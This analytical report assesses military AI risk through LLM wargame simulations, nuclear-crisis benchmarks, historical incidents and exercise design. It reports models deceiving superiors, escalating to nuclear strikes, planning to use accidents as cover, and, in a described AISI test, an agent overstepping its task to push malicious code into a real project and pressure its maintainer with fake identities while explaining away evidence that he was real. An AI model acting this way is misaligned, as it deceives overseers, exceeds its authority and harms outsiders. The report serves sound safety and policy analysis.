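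In more than 9,600 of these deception runs, the rate at which models gave an answer other than an admission ranged from 1% to 99%. Xu and colleagues report deception in 91.3% of cases, which appears to mean that 42 of the 46 usable pairings of a model with a scenario produced at least some deception. The average rate in the war scenarios was much lower, at 40% for models that had been attacking neighbours and 20% for those resisting an invasion. Blaming someone else was the most common kind of deception.

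The model had been told that its answer would become public and that an admission would bring a military blockade on its country. It could not tell its superior the truth privately. Some of its false answers therefore resemble a government spokesman's public lie more than an attempt to deceive the chain of command. In a further test, GPT-4o deceived an international court 71% of the time and its superior 44% of the time.

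GPT-4o also deceived more often when the penalty for an admission was harsher, giving deceptive answers 15% of the time when the penalty was diplomatic condemnation and 72% when it was nuclear retaliation. Adding the sentence "You should never forget your task" multiplied its deception rate by between 1.4 and 4.6, depending on the scenario. Since one sentence about the task had this effect, the goals in a prompt might also account for some of the strikes.

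### From arms races to nuclear crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier simulation in which eight copies of the same model each ran an imaginary nation for 14 days. Each day, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at the start, and the nations built up their armed forces even when no conflict had begun.

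The models with safety training rarely launched nuclear attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none, and such attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Nuclear attacks made up about 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without that training, which once explained an attack by writing, "We have it! Let's use it."

All these models are now obsolete, but the study raised the question of why models escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggested that scholars of international relations write more about how nations escalate than about how they calm a crisis, and that models learn this bias from this scholarship, but they did not test the idea. They also acknowledged not having sufficiently studied agents without conflicting goals. Even in the scenario they called neutral, some nations wanted to change the world order and others to preserve it.

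In a later, more elaborate simulation, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. Every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they would do and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

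At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, against targets such as military forces, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond talking about nuclear weapons. At least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, against cities, in 76% of games.

In *Shall we play a game*, from King's College London, Payne tested whether models would bluff, and they did. In mild confrontations, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at higher levels of escalation it usually went further than it had announced. Someone who tested it only in mild crises would therefore have trusted it too much.

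These models were playing heads of state, so nobody had the authority to refuse the nuclear strikes they chose, and none of those strikes exceeded their authority. Both studies are about how readily models escalate. They can help explain why a weapon's controller might come under pressure to exceed its limits, but they don't test whether it would.

### Accidents that went beyond the leader's choice

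Payne's game did include one kind of unauthorised action. When a leader chose any nuclear-level action, even an announcement, the program sometimes replaced it with one that was one to three steps more severe. These accidents represented miscommunication, technical failure or a subordinate acting without permission. The chance of one was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knew that the action was accidental.

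Accidents happened in 86% of the games. In one, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into an all-out strategic attack. In another, an accident turned its final nuclear warning into an all-out attack. Gemini deliberately launched the tournament's only other all-out attack.

The number of accidents follows largely from the probabilities Payne chose, so it isn't evidence of how often real systems would fail. The way the models responded to accidents is more informative. They could have used their public statements to admit an accident, but Payne quotes all three considering how to exploit one. Claude, for example, reasoned that an accident might provide "cover" for escalating on purpose, because the opponent would see both moves as a single strategy. Such a model might advise an admiral to keep quiet about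 a real misfire.

### When the models were told to win

In September 2026, League and Dawson reported in War on the Rocks that they had expected their own models to escalate and had been surprised. The models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. When the models set their own aims, they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides still avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models began using nuclear weapons.

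League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives, not the model's disposition. They are arguing against Panda and Reddie, who think models escalate because their training text contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say their results aren't conclusive. Unlike Payne's models, theirs had no set goals at first and could describe any move instead of choosing from a menu, so nobody can tell which difference kept the peace. The comparison within their own game is easier to interpret, because the main change before the nuclear strikes was Red's new objective.

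Payne's game also gave the models strong objectives. In one scenario, the side holding more territory after 15 turns would win a whole mineral concession and the other would get nothing. In another, the briefing said that survival required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy could strike. The scoring also favored escalation. Whichever side took the more severe action gained territory, and a threat against cities had its full effect only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Civilian deaths did not count against either side. The models never saw the scores attached to the actions, but they saw the results each turn and could learn that escalation was rewarded.

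Deadlines seemed to matter most for GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it lost every game against the other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in only one of six games. With a deadline, it used them in all eight games and won six. Payne warns that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

Other simulations have produced more limited wars. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear use tended to appear when a side was about to lose a conventional campaign, and usually stayed limited. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining, whereas every one of Payne's games had a clear winner.

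### Why 95% and 2% are closer than they look

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a standard test for comparing models, collected the largest set of answers, about 380,000, by putting 151 scenarios to eight models. About half of the scenarios concern a crisis in which a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The model recommends one of five responses: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

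Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers to these crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that advisory software that suggests such threats so often could make them seem normal.

These figures look irreconcilable with Payne's, but he counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's 21 games had 329 turns with two decisions in each, or about 31 decisions per game. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the share of games with at least one would be

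1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47, or 47%.

A 9% chance of nuclear use per decision would be enough to produce it in 95% of games. The actual share of decisions in Payne's games was probably higher than 9%, because one strike tends to provoke others. A gap therefore remains, but it is much smaller than it appears from the headline numbers. This also matters to a navy because a low rate per decision can become a high rate over a long crisis.

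The benchmark results also give reason to distrust small samples. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of those questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A few runs of one scenario, such as League and Dawson's, could easily have come out differently.

### Goals, menus and training

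In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same goal and the same options. Each model advised a nuclear-armed state whose leaders expected to win. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. In one version, the state was already winning comfortably, so a launch was unnecessary. When the prompt for this version was in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs, and four other models, including GPT-5.2, launched every time.

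Models given the same goal and options behave very differently from one another. A single model's behavior can also vary greatly between studies, as GPT-5.2's did.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, without a deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 games |
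| Payne, with a deadline | Beat a rival before time ran out | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | Win with one final move and no risk of retaliation | 90 of 90 runs in English |

Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2, so these rates may not describe current systems. But they are evidence against explaining the behavior by disposition alone or by goals alone. A goal seems to bring out a tendency that is much stronger in some models than in others.

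Alarming language alone has a smaller effect. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the rate of nuclear threats and use rose by 4 to 8 percentage points in three models and did not change significantly in the other five. The country the model was advising mattered more. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Xu and colleagues also found that strike rates changed when they replaced Solaris with real countries.

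The fixed menu probably explains part of Xu and colleagues' results, because it offered no peaceful way out. When they let GPT-4o abandon the task, catastrophic actions fell significantly but remained frequent. A lack of exits can't explain Payne's results, because his menu had eight kinds of concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. Conceding would have meant losing ground, so the models' goal may explain why they never did it.

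Jensen and colleagues checked their menu of options by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics, the alternatives that models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, and only one of 40 had a nuclear element. This suggests that the menu did little to cause the nuclear recommendations, at least in a test with a single decision.

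Training is the hardest explanation to test, because companies don't publish what their models have read. Touchent tested it indirectly by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same English prompt with an instruction to reason in either English or Japanese. The model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned the moral consequences, which the prompt never did. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more strongly with their victims. That would support Panda and Reddie's view that training text matters, but the effect did not appear in every model.

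Safety training also seems to matter, judging by how differently GPT-4-Base and GPT-4 behaved. However, GPT-4-Base had also not been trained to follow instructions, so some of its attacks may have been close to random.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could separate these causes by varying them independently in the same crises. Each model would play some games with no assigned goal, some with the goal of keeping what its country already holds, and some with the goal of winning. In half of the games, models would choose moves from a fixed menu that includes several ways to back down. In the other half, they would write their own moves, and judges who didn't know the model's goal would classify them.

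If League and Dawson are right, every model should use nuclear weapons more often when its goal is to win, in both formats. If disposition matters more than the goal, the same models should be the most aggressive whatever the goal. If menus cause the aggression, all the models should be less aggressive when they can make free-form moves.

Different companies' models differ in many ways besides their training text, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that text. Researchers would need copies of a single model whose weights they can modify. They could train one copy further on histories of crises that leaders defused, another on an equal amount of writing about coercion, and a third on unrelated text. If Panda and Reddie's explanation is right, the first copy should escalate least and the second most.

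The experiment would be large but feasible. Researchers would need about 200 games in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 10% rate of nuclear use from a 20% rate. Four models, three goals and two formats make 24 groups, or 4,800 games, the same number as Xu and colleagues' decision runs. The games should cover many different crises, since the results of 200 games about one crisis would mostly reflect that crisis. Human experts should play some of the games, as they did in the Stanford comparison, because without human results nobody could tell whether a model's rate is unusually high.

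Even if goals turn out to be the main cause, a navy would still have reason to worry, because commanders always give their forces objectives and some will prove impossible. For a weapon's controller, the most useful addition would be a firm limit in half of the games, such as a ban on firing without permission. This could show whether a model that is told to win, and is losing, still keeps to the limit.

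## Real incidents compared with the scenarios

In the simulations with language models, some models launched a strike after a supervisor had refused permission. In the best-documented military incidents, people trusted false information, or a weapon that had permission to fire hit the wrong target, but nobody had refused permission. One of the oldest cases began when data from an invented attack entered a live warning system.

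### The missile alert of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. So did screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US nuclear bomber and missile forces. About ten fighters took off from bases in the US and Canada, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president on board.

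Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no launches, and the alert ended after about six minutes. GAO's 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* explained that simulated attack data from a test had entered the live system. NORAD had been testing software on its operational computers and later built a separate test facility.

The warning computers had authority only to report. The officers, who had authority to launch fighters, did so based on false information. No AI was involved, but otherwise this was a case of mistaken reliance.

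Any Soviet officers who noticed the aircraft taking off during the alert would have had to guess why, much as RAND's players had to guess the purpose of a lone destroyer. Within days, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to President Jimmy Carter that such errors were extremely dangerous.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies radar tracks by how they move. It can fire automatically or only on its crew's command. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

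The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the official inquiry, the software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault on board. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They thought a missile was heading towards them, and the self-defence rules allowed them to shoot it down.

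The inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The crew's training had covered generic threats more than it covered false alarms, and the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the US. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Ten days later, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew had the launchers on standby but the software set to fire automatically. When a headquarters ordered the launchers brought to "ready", the system fired without anyone having specifically ordered a shot.

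Both cases were wrong-target breaches. The battery crew that shot down the Tornado also relied on a label they couldn't check. Nothing stopped either shot, and a better stop command wouldn't have helped, because the people involved believed a missile was about to hit them.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach made sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

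When friendly sorties so greatly outnumber enemy missiles, even very accurate software is dangerous. Suppose it correctly labels every enemy missile and mistakes only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over the campaign, it would correctly label nine missiles and mislabel about four friendly sorties, so nearly a third of the "missiles" would be friendly aircraft. Even the most accurate version of the weapon in the Stanford game would do far worse.

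The Board also found that the system for electronically identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, and that many training exercises had already shown this. It was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Even when an exercise reveals a dangerous fault years in advance, it may save no lives if nobody fixes the fault.

### The Chinese ship and the chatbot

The third case involves current AI, but the evidence for it is much weaker. On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

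According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo manifest in the spring, during the war between the US and Iran. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Commanders planned an armed boarding, and military aircraft were already in the air.

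The operation stopped when officials learned that AI had generated the report, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

If CNN's sources are right, this was almost entirely a case of mistaken reliance. The chatbot had no authority over ships or boarding parties and only answered a question. The analyst was authorized to write reports but apparently didn't check this one properly. There were people at every stage between the chatbot and the boarding party, but those further along received a standard report and had little reason to suspect that its central claim came from a chatbot.

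The whole account rests on the anonymous sources, since neither the command nor the Pentagon had issued a statement. The claim that the error "almost started a war" comes from one source and is a prediction about how China would have responded. The sequence of events deserves more confidence than that prediction, although a document or a named witness would make the evidence for it much stronger.

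### A model that attacked a real software project

The evidence is far better for an incident in July 2026, because the organisation that caused it kept records and published them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity challenge in which AI agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

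The maintainer refused the code. Separately, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and the institute shut down all the runs within an hour. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been monitoring the test as it ran. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance and the margin had been narrow.

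AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because models with safety training had not seemed to need such an instruction. A human tester would have understood that the permission covered only the simulated network, but the agent acted as though the lack of a prohibition allowed it to go further.

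In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. Xu and colleagues' simulation was similar, in that only a nuclear strike could win the war. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking limits. But that doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes went beyond the task even when they had the instructions they needed.

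Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters. If this was a mistake, the attack would be a wrong-target breach. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulated environment. They also asked it directly about the maintainer.

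After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. With a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model's arguments were also one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues found many invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated and none that the maintainer was real. For example, the model inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers think the model was reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but concede that their evidence for this is indirect.

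The original incident fits the wrong-target category only loosely, because the model had evidence that its target was real but tended to explain that evidence away. The three attacks after "DO NOT ATTACK" come closer to refused orders. However, they happened in simulation, and that instruction appeared in the model's own summary, where it may carry less weight than one from a user. With 25 samples, the true rate of such attacks could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%.

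This incident shows that a model can exceed its task outside fiction, but not that a model controlling a weapon would do so. AISI says the public can't get these models in the configuration it tested, though a military customer might get something closer to it. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Intercept report that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a custom tool with "minimal refusal rates". A tool with a low refusal rate need not be worse at keeping to its limits, but the buyer would have to test both.

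### When exercises and reality get mixed up

In 1979, people took an exercise for reality. The agents in 2026 made the opposite mistake, or at least talked as if they had.

In cybersecurity tests separate from AISI's, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how three models reacted to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that the targets were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 also recognised this, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest, a research prototype, stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

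Armed forces face both risks when they connect AI agents to their networks. Exercises often include realistic intelligence reports, like the fictional assessment of worldwide attacks that RAND gave its players. If someone leaves such a report in a shared database, software that searches it may later combine the report with genuine intelligence. The chatbot in the ship case reportedly combined sources similarly, although no one has said that they included exercise data. A human reader might notice the word "EXERCISE" at the top of a page, but a summary made by software could leave it out.

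The opposite risk is that an agent in an exercise still has access to real weapons, messages or supplies. Telling the agent that everything is simulated makes this worse, because it then has a reason to ignore signs of real harm. Separate networks protect against both mistakes, and so do access credentials that expire when the exercise ends.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could then resume most of its work. NORAD's separate test facility served a similar purpose nearly half a century earlier.

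### What the exercises got right and what they missed

The Stanford game most closely resembles the Patriot cases. But its players treated a human decision before each shot as a safeguard, and the Tornado's crew died even though people had decided to fire. Human approval helps only if the person has time and a second source of information. A future version of the game could show some teams a mistaken shot that a human had approved, to see whether they still recommend the same limits.

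The RAND deterrence game rightly drew attention to confused signals between opponents, but the failure involving the lone destroyer was more unusual than the chatbot's. In the chatbot's case, the report about the ship was easy to understand and looked routine, which is probably why it got so far. Exercises about AI advisers should include ordinary errors like this one.

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency worried most about finding out who was behind an attack and shutting it down. AISI could do both quickly because it was running its own agents on its own machines. But one agent had left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so stopping a single run would not have removed everything the agent had set up.

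None of the three military cases resembles Hamilton's story of a drone that attacks its operator. That is some evidence about the systems of 1979 and 2003, which could not plan around a commander, but weaker evidence about agents that can plan. Xu and colleagues' simulations and AISI's replays both suggest that such agents can refuse orders, at least under pressure and with a hard goal.

In each case that ended safely, someone consulted a source other than the machine's output or refused to be hurried. The NORAD officers contacted the radar stations, officials looked into where the ship report had come from, and the maintainer rejected the code. The Patriot crews had too little time and information to do the same. For a navy, a second source of information is therefore at least as important as a switch.

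### Why a few known cases can't give a rate

These incidents can show what is possible, but not how often it happens. Calculating a rate requires a complete count of the failures and a count of the occasions on which one could have occurred, and governments publish neither for military AI.

Some failures are also much easier to hide than others. Suppose there are 100 shootdowns of friendly aircraft and 100 false intelligence reports that officers catch in time. If the public learns of 90 of the shootdowns and five of the reports, shootdowns will look 18 times as common. The small number of known refused orders could therefore mean that refusals are rare, that armed forces keep them secret, or that few fielded systems can refuse orders yet.

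Companies' records have similar gaps. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors and guardrails, mostly in tests whose results are not public. When OpenAI disclosed six cases in September 2026, it warned against using them to judge how often such behaviour occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

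Even with good records, the error rate depends on what one counts. In Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one in roughly 20,000, which is the rate a pilot deciding whether to fly would care about. But the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles besides those two aircraft, so a crew deciding whether to fire would care that nearly one target in five was friendly.

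The figures for AI agents vary even more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the count for Mythos 5 in the original test. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports what happened when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges.

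| Setting | What counts as a failure | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review of its past cyber tests, all models (Help Net Security) | Unauthorised access to real organisations after reaching the internet | 3 incidents in 141,006 runs |
| AISI's original test, Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Unsanctioned action affecting real people or organisations | 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| Simulated challenges, Mythos 5 (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% of runs |
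| Replays from one point, Mythos 5 (Kumari) | Starting the attack on the software project | 83% of runs |

The replays give the highest figure partly because they start at a point after which the model went on to attack in the original run. The review of past tests gives the lowest partly because most of those runs probably had no route to the internet. None of the four figures measures how often Mythos 5 would exceed its authority in a headquarters, where the tasks, tools and supervision would all be different.

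Rates also go out of date quickly, and newer models are harder to measure. In the simulated challenges, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 never did. But Anthropic's newer models were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would hold in a situation the models believed was real.

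The 1979 alert is unusually well documented because two US senators, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, investigated the warning system the following year. They found that between January 1979 and June 1980 it had produced about 3,700 routine alarms and another 147 serious enough for officers to consider whether an attack was under way. Newspapers reported only a few of these alarms at the time.

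## How the design of an exercise limits what it can show

Exercises can make up for the shortage of well-recorded incidents by producing as many cases as somebody will pay for. But their designers decide which situations the players face, whom to invite and what to record, and these decisions limit what anyone can conclude. Two more exercises show how much the findings depend on the starting premise.

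### Four nuclear futures

In April 2025 a US think tank gathered more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society in Washington to discuss AI in nuclear command, control and communications. This is the network of sensors, people and links through which a government would detect a nuclear attack and order a response. The booklet for the day, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, contains no unfolding crisis. It describes four imaginary worlds that differ in how far AI has spread into nuclear systems and how strong the international rules are:

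- *AI Stability Zone*: AI is everywhere, but nearly all nuclear powers have agreed on rules, and software may not change or recommend nuclear targets.
- *AI Arms Race*: AI is spreading without rules, and software updates target lists by itself.
- *Human-Controlled Stability*: states keep AI to support work such as logistics, though some may have crept into intelligence and cyber defence.
- *Asymmetric Instability*: the US and China hold back, while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea do not.

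One of the booklet's 18 questions asks which eight to ten decisions or events would have to happen by 2030 for a world to come about. A good answer turns a story into a list of warning signs. The booklet also asks participants not to "fight the scenario". This prevents long arguments about whether Pakistan would really do what a scenario describes, but it also discourages experts from saying that a scenario makes no sense, which might be the most useful thing they could tell the group.

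Participants could tell from the worlds' names which ones were stable, and the description of the arms race told them that errors could spiral before people could intervene. A group that found the arms race dangerous was therefore repeating the booklet. In the other three worlds, AI errors have already caused near misses, so the workshop couldn't show whether governments would accept limits without a near miss.

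Philip Reiner, the Institute's chief executive, said its work on the subject in general had shown that purchasing can't keep up with innovation, and that the people who run nuclear command systems distrust powerful new tools and the data behind them. He expects AI to gradually enter warning, intelligence and planning anyway. *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), the Institute's account of the day, doesn't connect these points to particular worlds, so it is hard to tell what the four-world design contributed.

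### A company the government can't easily disown

Shamir and colleagues ran exercises in RAND's Day After format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded the developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own failure and accepting the political damage.

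Stanford's players had no such stake in the weapon that misfired. In real armed forces, the people who investigate a misfire may work for the organisation that bought and approved the weapon, so the European premise is more realistic in this respect. That premise also showed how much the players depended on the developer, since they had no reliable way to measure the model's risks and had to work with whatever the company chose to tell them. They wanted their own technical experts and a better flow of information from developers.

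In the second turn, a rival model appeared that was just as capable, had few safety constraints and was free for anyone to download. The government's influence over its favoured company was now of little use, and the players had to discuss how to monitor a model that anyone could run. They also spent time debating whether they faced a crisis or a routine problem, because they had not agreed on what would count as a crisis.

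The script created the conflict of interest, so these exercises don't show that European governments would shield a failing company. Showing that would require comparing these groups with others whose government had no stake in the company.

### The exercises side by side

In the European exercises, FlowGPT did what its criminal users asked, so these exercises do not fit any of the five kinds of breach. The table includes them because a navy could face the same conflict of interest.

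| Exercise | Kind of breach | Imposed, or could it fail to occur? | Who played the AI | Who decided | Runs | Record | What one may infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton's drone | Refused order | Imposed by the story | Nobody | The storyteller | None | An argument | This scoring rewards an attack |
| RAND deterrence game | Unintended effect | Could fail to occur | Players and written rules | A team for each side | One recounted in detail | Moves and autonomy settings | How such a crisis might escalate |
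| Stanford misfire game | Wrong target | Imposed | The script | 214 experts | 48 teams | Choices from 21 actions | How such experts limit a weapon and respond to a misfire |
| Robot Insurgency | Loss of control | Imposed | The script | 50 analysts and officials | 4 | Notes on judgements and requests | What advisers think is missing |
| Xu and colleagues' simulations | Refused order, or acting without permission | Could fail to occur | Language models | 12 language models | 4,800 in the main test | Actions and written reasoning | How often those models act under that pressure |
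| Payne's nuclear crises | Accidental escalation | Random | Language models, plus a program for accidents | 3 language models | 21 | Predictions, announcements and moves | How those models escalate and respond to accidents |
| Nuclear command workshop | Several, mostly in the background | Imposed | The booklet | More than 60 officials and experts | One day, four worlds | Discussion of 18 questions | Which questions such a group raises |
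| RAND's European exercises | Criminal misuse | Imposed | The script | 15–20 officials per session | 3 | Issues and priorities | What worries officials who depend on a firm they backed |

### Scripting the breach or leaving it to chance

A scripted breach gives every group the same problem, but it also teaches players that AI in an exercise always fails. An officer who has encountered AI only in such exercises gets no practice at the more ordinary task of deciding whether anything has gone wrong.

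A breach that arises from play, like the missile battle in RAND's deterrence game, is more informative about how breaches happen than a scripted one. But designers can't count on a breach occurring unscripted. If one team in four had a breach, a study with 48 teams would yield only about 12 cases, perhaps mostly from teams that took more risks.

A random draw avoids that bias as long as the players' choices don't affect the odds. Payne's accidents don't quite meet this condition, because they could happen only to a leader who had chosen a nuclear-level action.

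Scripting has another cost. The best-known case for wargames as a research method comes from Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, who recommend them for rare events and for subjects where evidence is hard to observe. Their argument rests on ecological validity, the extent to which people behave in a test as they would in the real world. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, lists the four advantages they claim over other methods:

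- the players are more immersed
- elite players resemble real decision-makers more closely than typical survey respondents do
- the players interact with one another
- the players face the consequences of their own decisions

The Stanford game, which Jacquelyn Schneider helped design, gives up the last of these to make the teams' answers comparable. In that respect it is closer to a survey that people fill in as a group. Lin-Greenberg and co-authors acknowledge this kind of trade-off and say the choice should depend on the research question.

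### Menus and free moves

A fixed menu of actions makes players' answers easy to count, but players can't pick what isn't on it. When players may do anything, they can surprise the designers with moves that few menus would have included, such as a blockade of one port by one destroyer.

Somebody then has to decide what a free move achieves. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, warn that the people who make these rulings can steer a game, in the worst case towards a result that justifies a sponsor's programme. Tecott adds that these people often work in a hurry and out of sight, and may want to teach a lesson. An instructor who wants officers to leave more worried about nuclear war, for example, might make escalation easier than a researcher would. The rulings are sometimes rough guesses, and Tecott suggests that mathematical models of military campaigns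 could inform them.

Letting players choose their own moves shifts the designers' influence from the list of options to the judging, where it is harder to see. In simulations with language models, the effect of the list of options is also hard to separate from the effect of the goal.

### Experts and serving officials

Only 17 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were current or former officials. A member of the Forecasting Research Institute calls such people "very difficult to reach" in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. RAND's solution is an exercise that takes two hours and needs no preparation, which attracts busier people but leaves little time for detail.

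It isn't clear how much the players' backgrounds matter. RAND's games in the 1950s ended differently when mathematicians played them than when social scientists did, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021). But many of Schneider's undergraduates played much as professionals do.

Whether outside experts can stand in for officials probably depends on what the exercise is for. Experts may be good enough for studying how people weigh a weapon's accuracy against its speed. But if a group of outside analysts says that the government has no plan for shutting down infected machines, they may not know about a secret one. An official might know about it but be unable to say so in an unclassified meeting. The nuclear workshop used hypothetical worlds partly to get around that restriction.

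Playing a role can also make officials more frank. Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) quotes a 1987 essay in which Schelling noted that players can try out policies they wouldn't yet want to be responsible for proposing. They can also criticise their own agency while playing someone else. Organisers who publish remarks under the players' names would lose this benefit.

### One long game or many short ones

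Fifty people played Robot Insurgency for two hours each, about 100 hours of players' time in total. One full-day game with 12 players would have used about the same total. A long game lets events build on one another, as they did in RAND's deterrence game.

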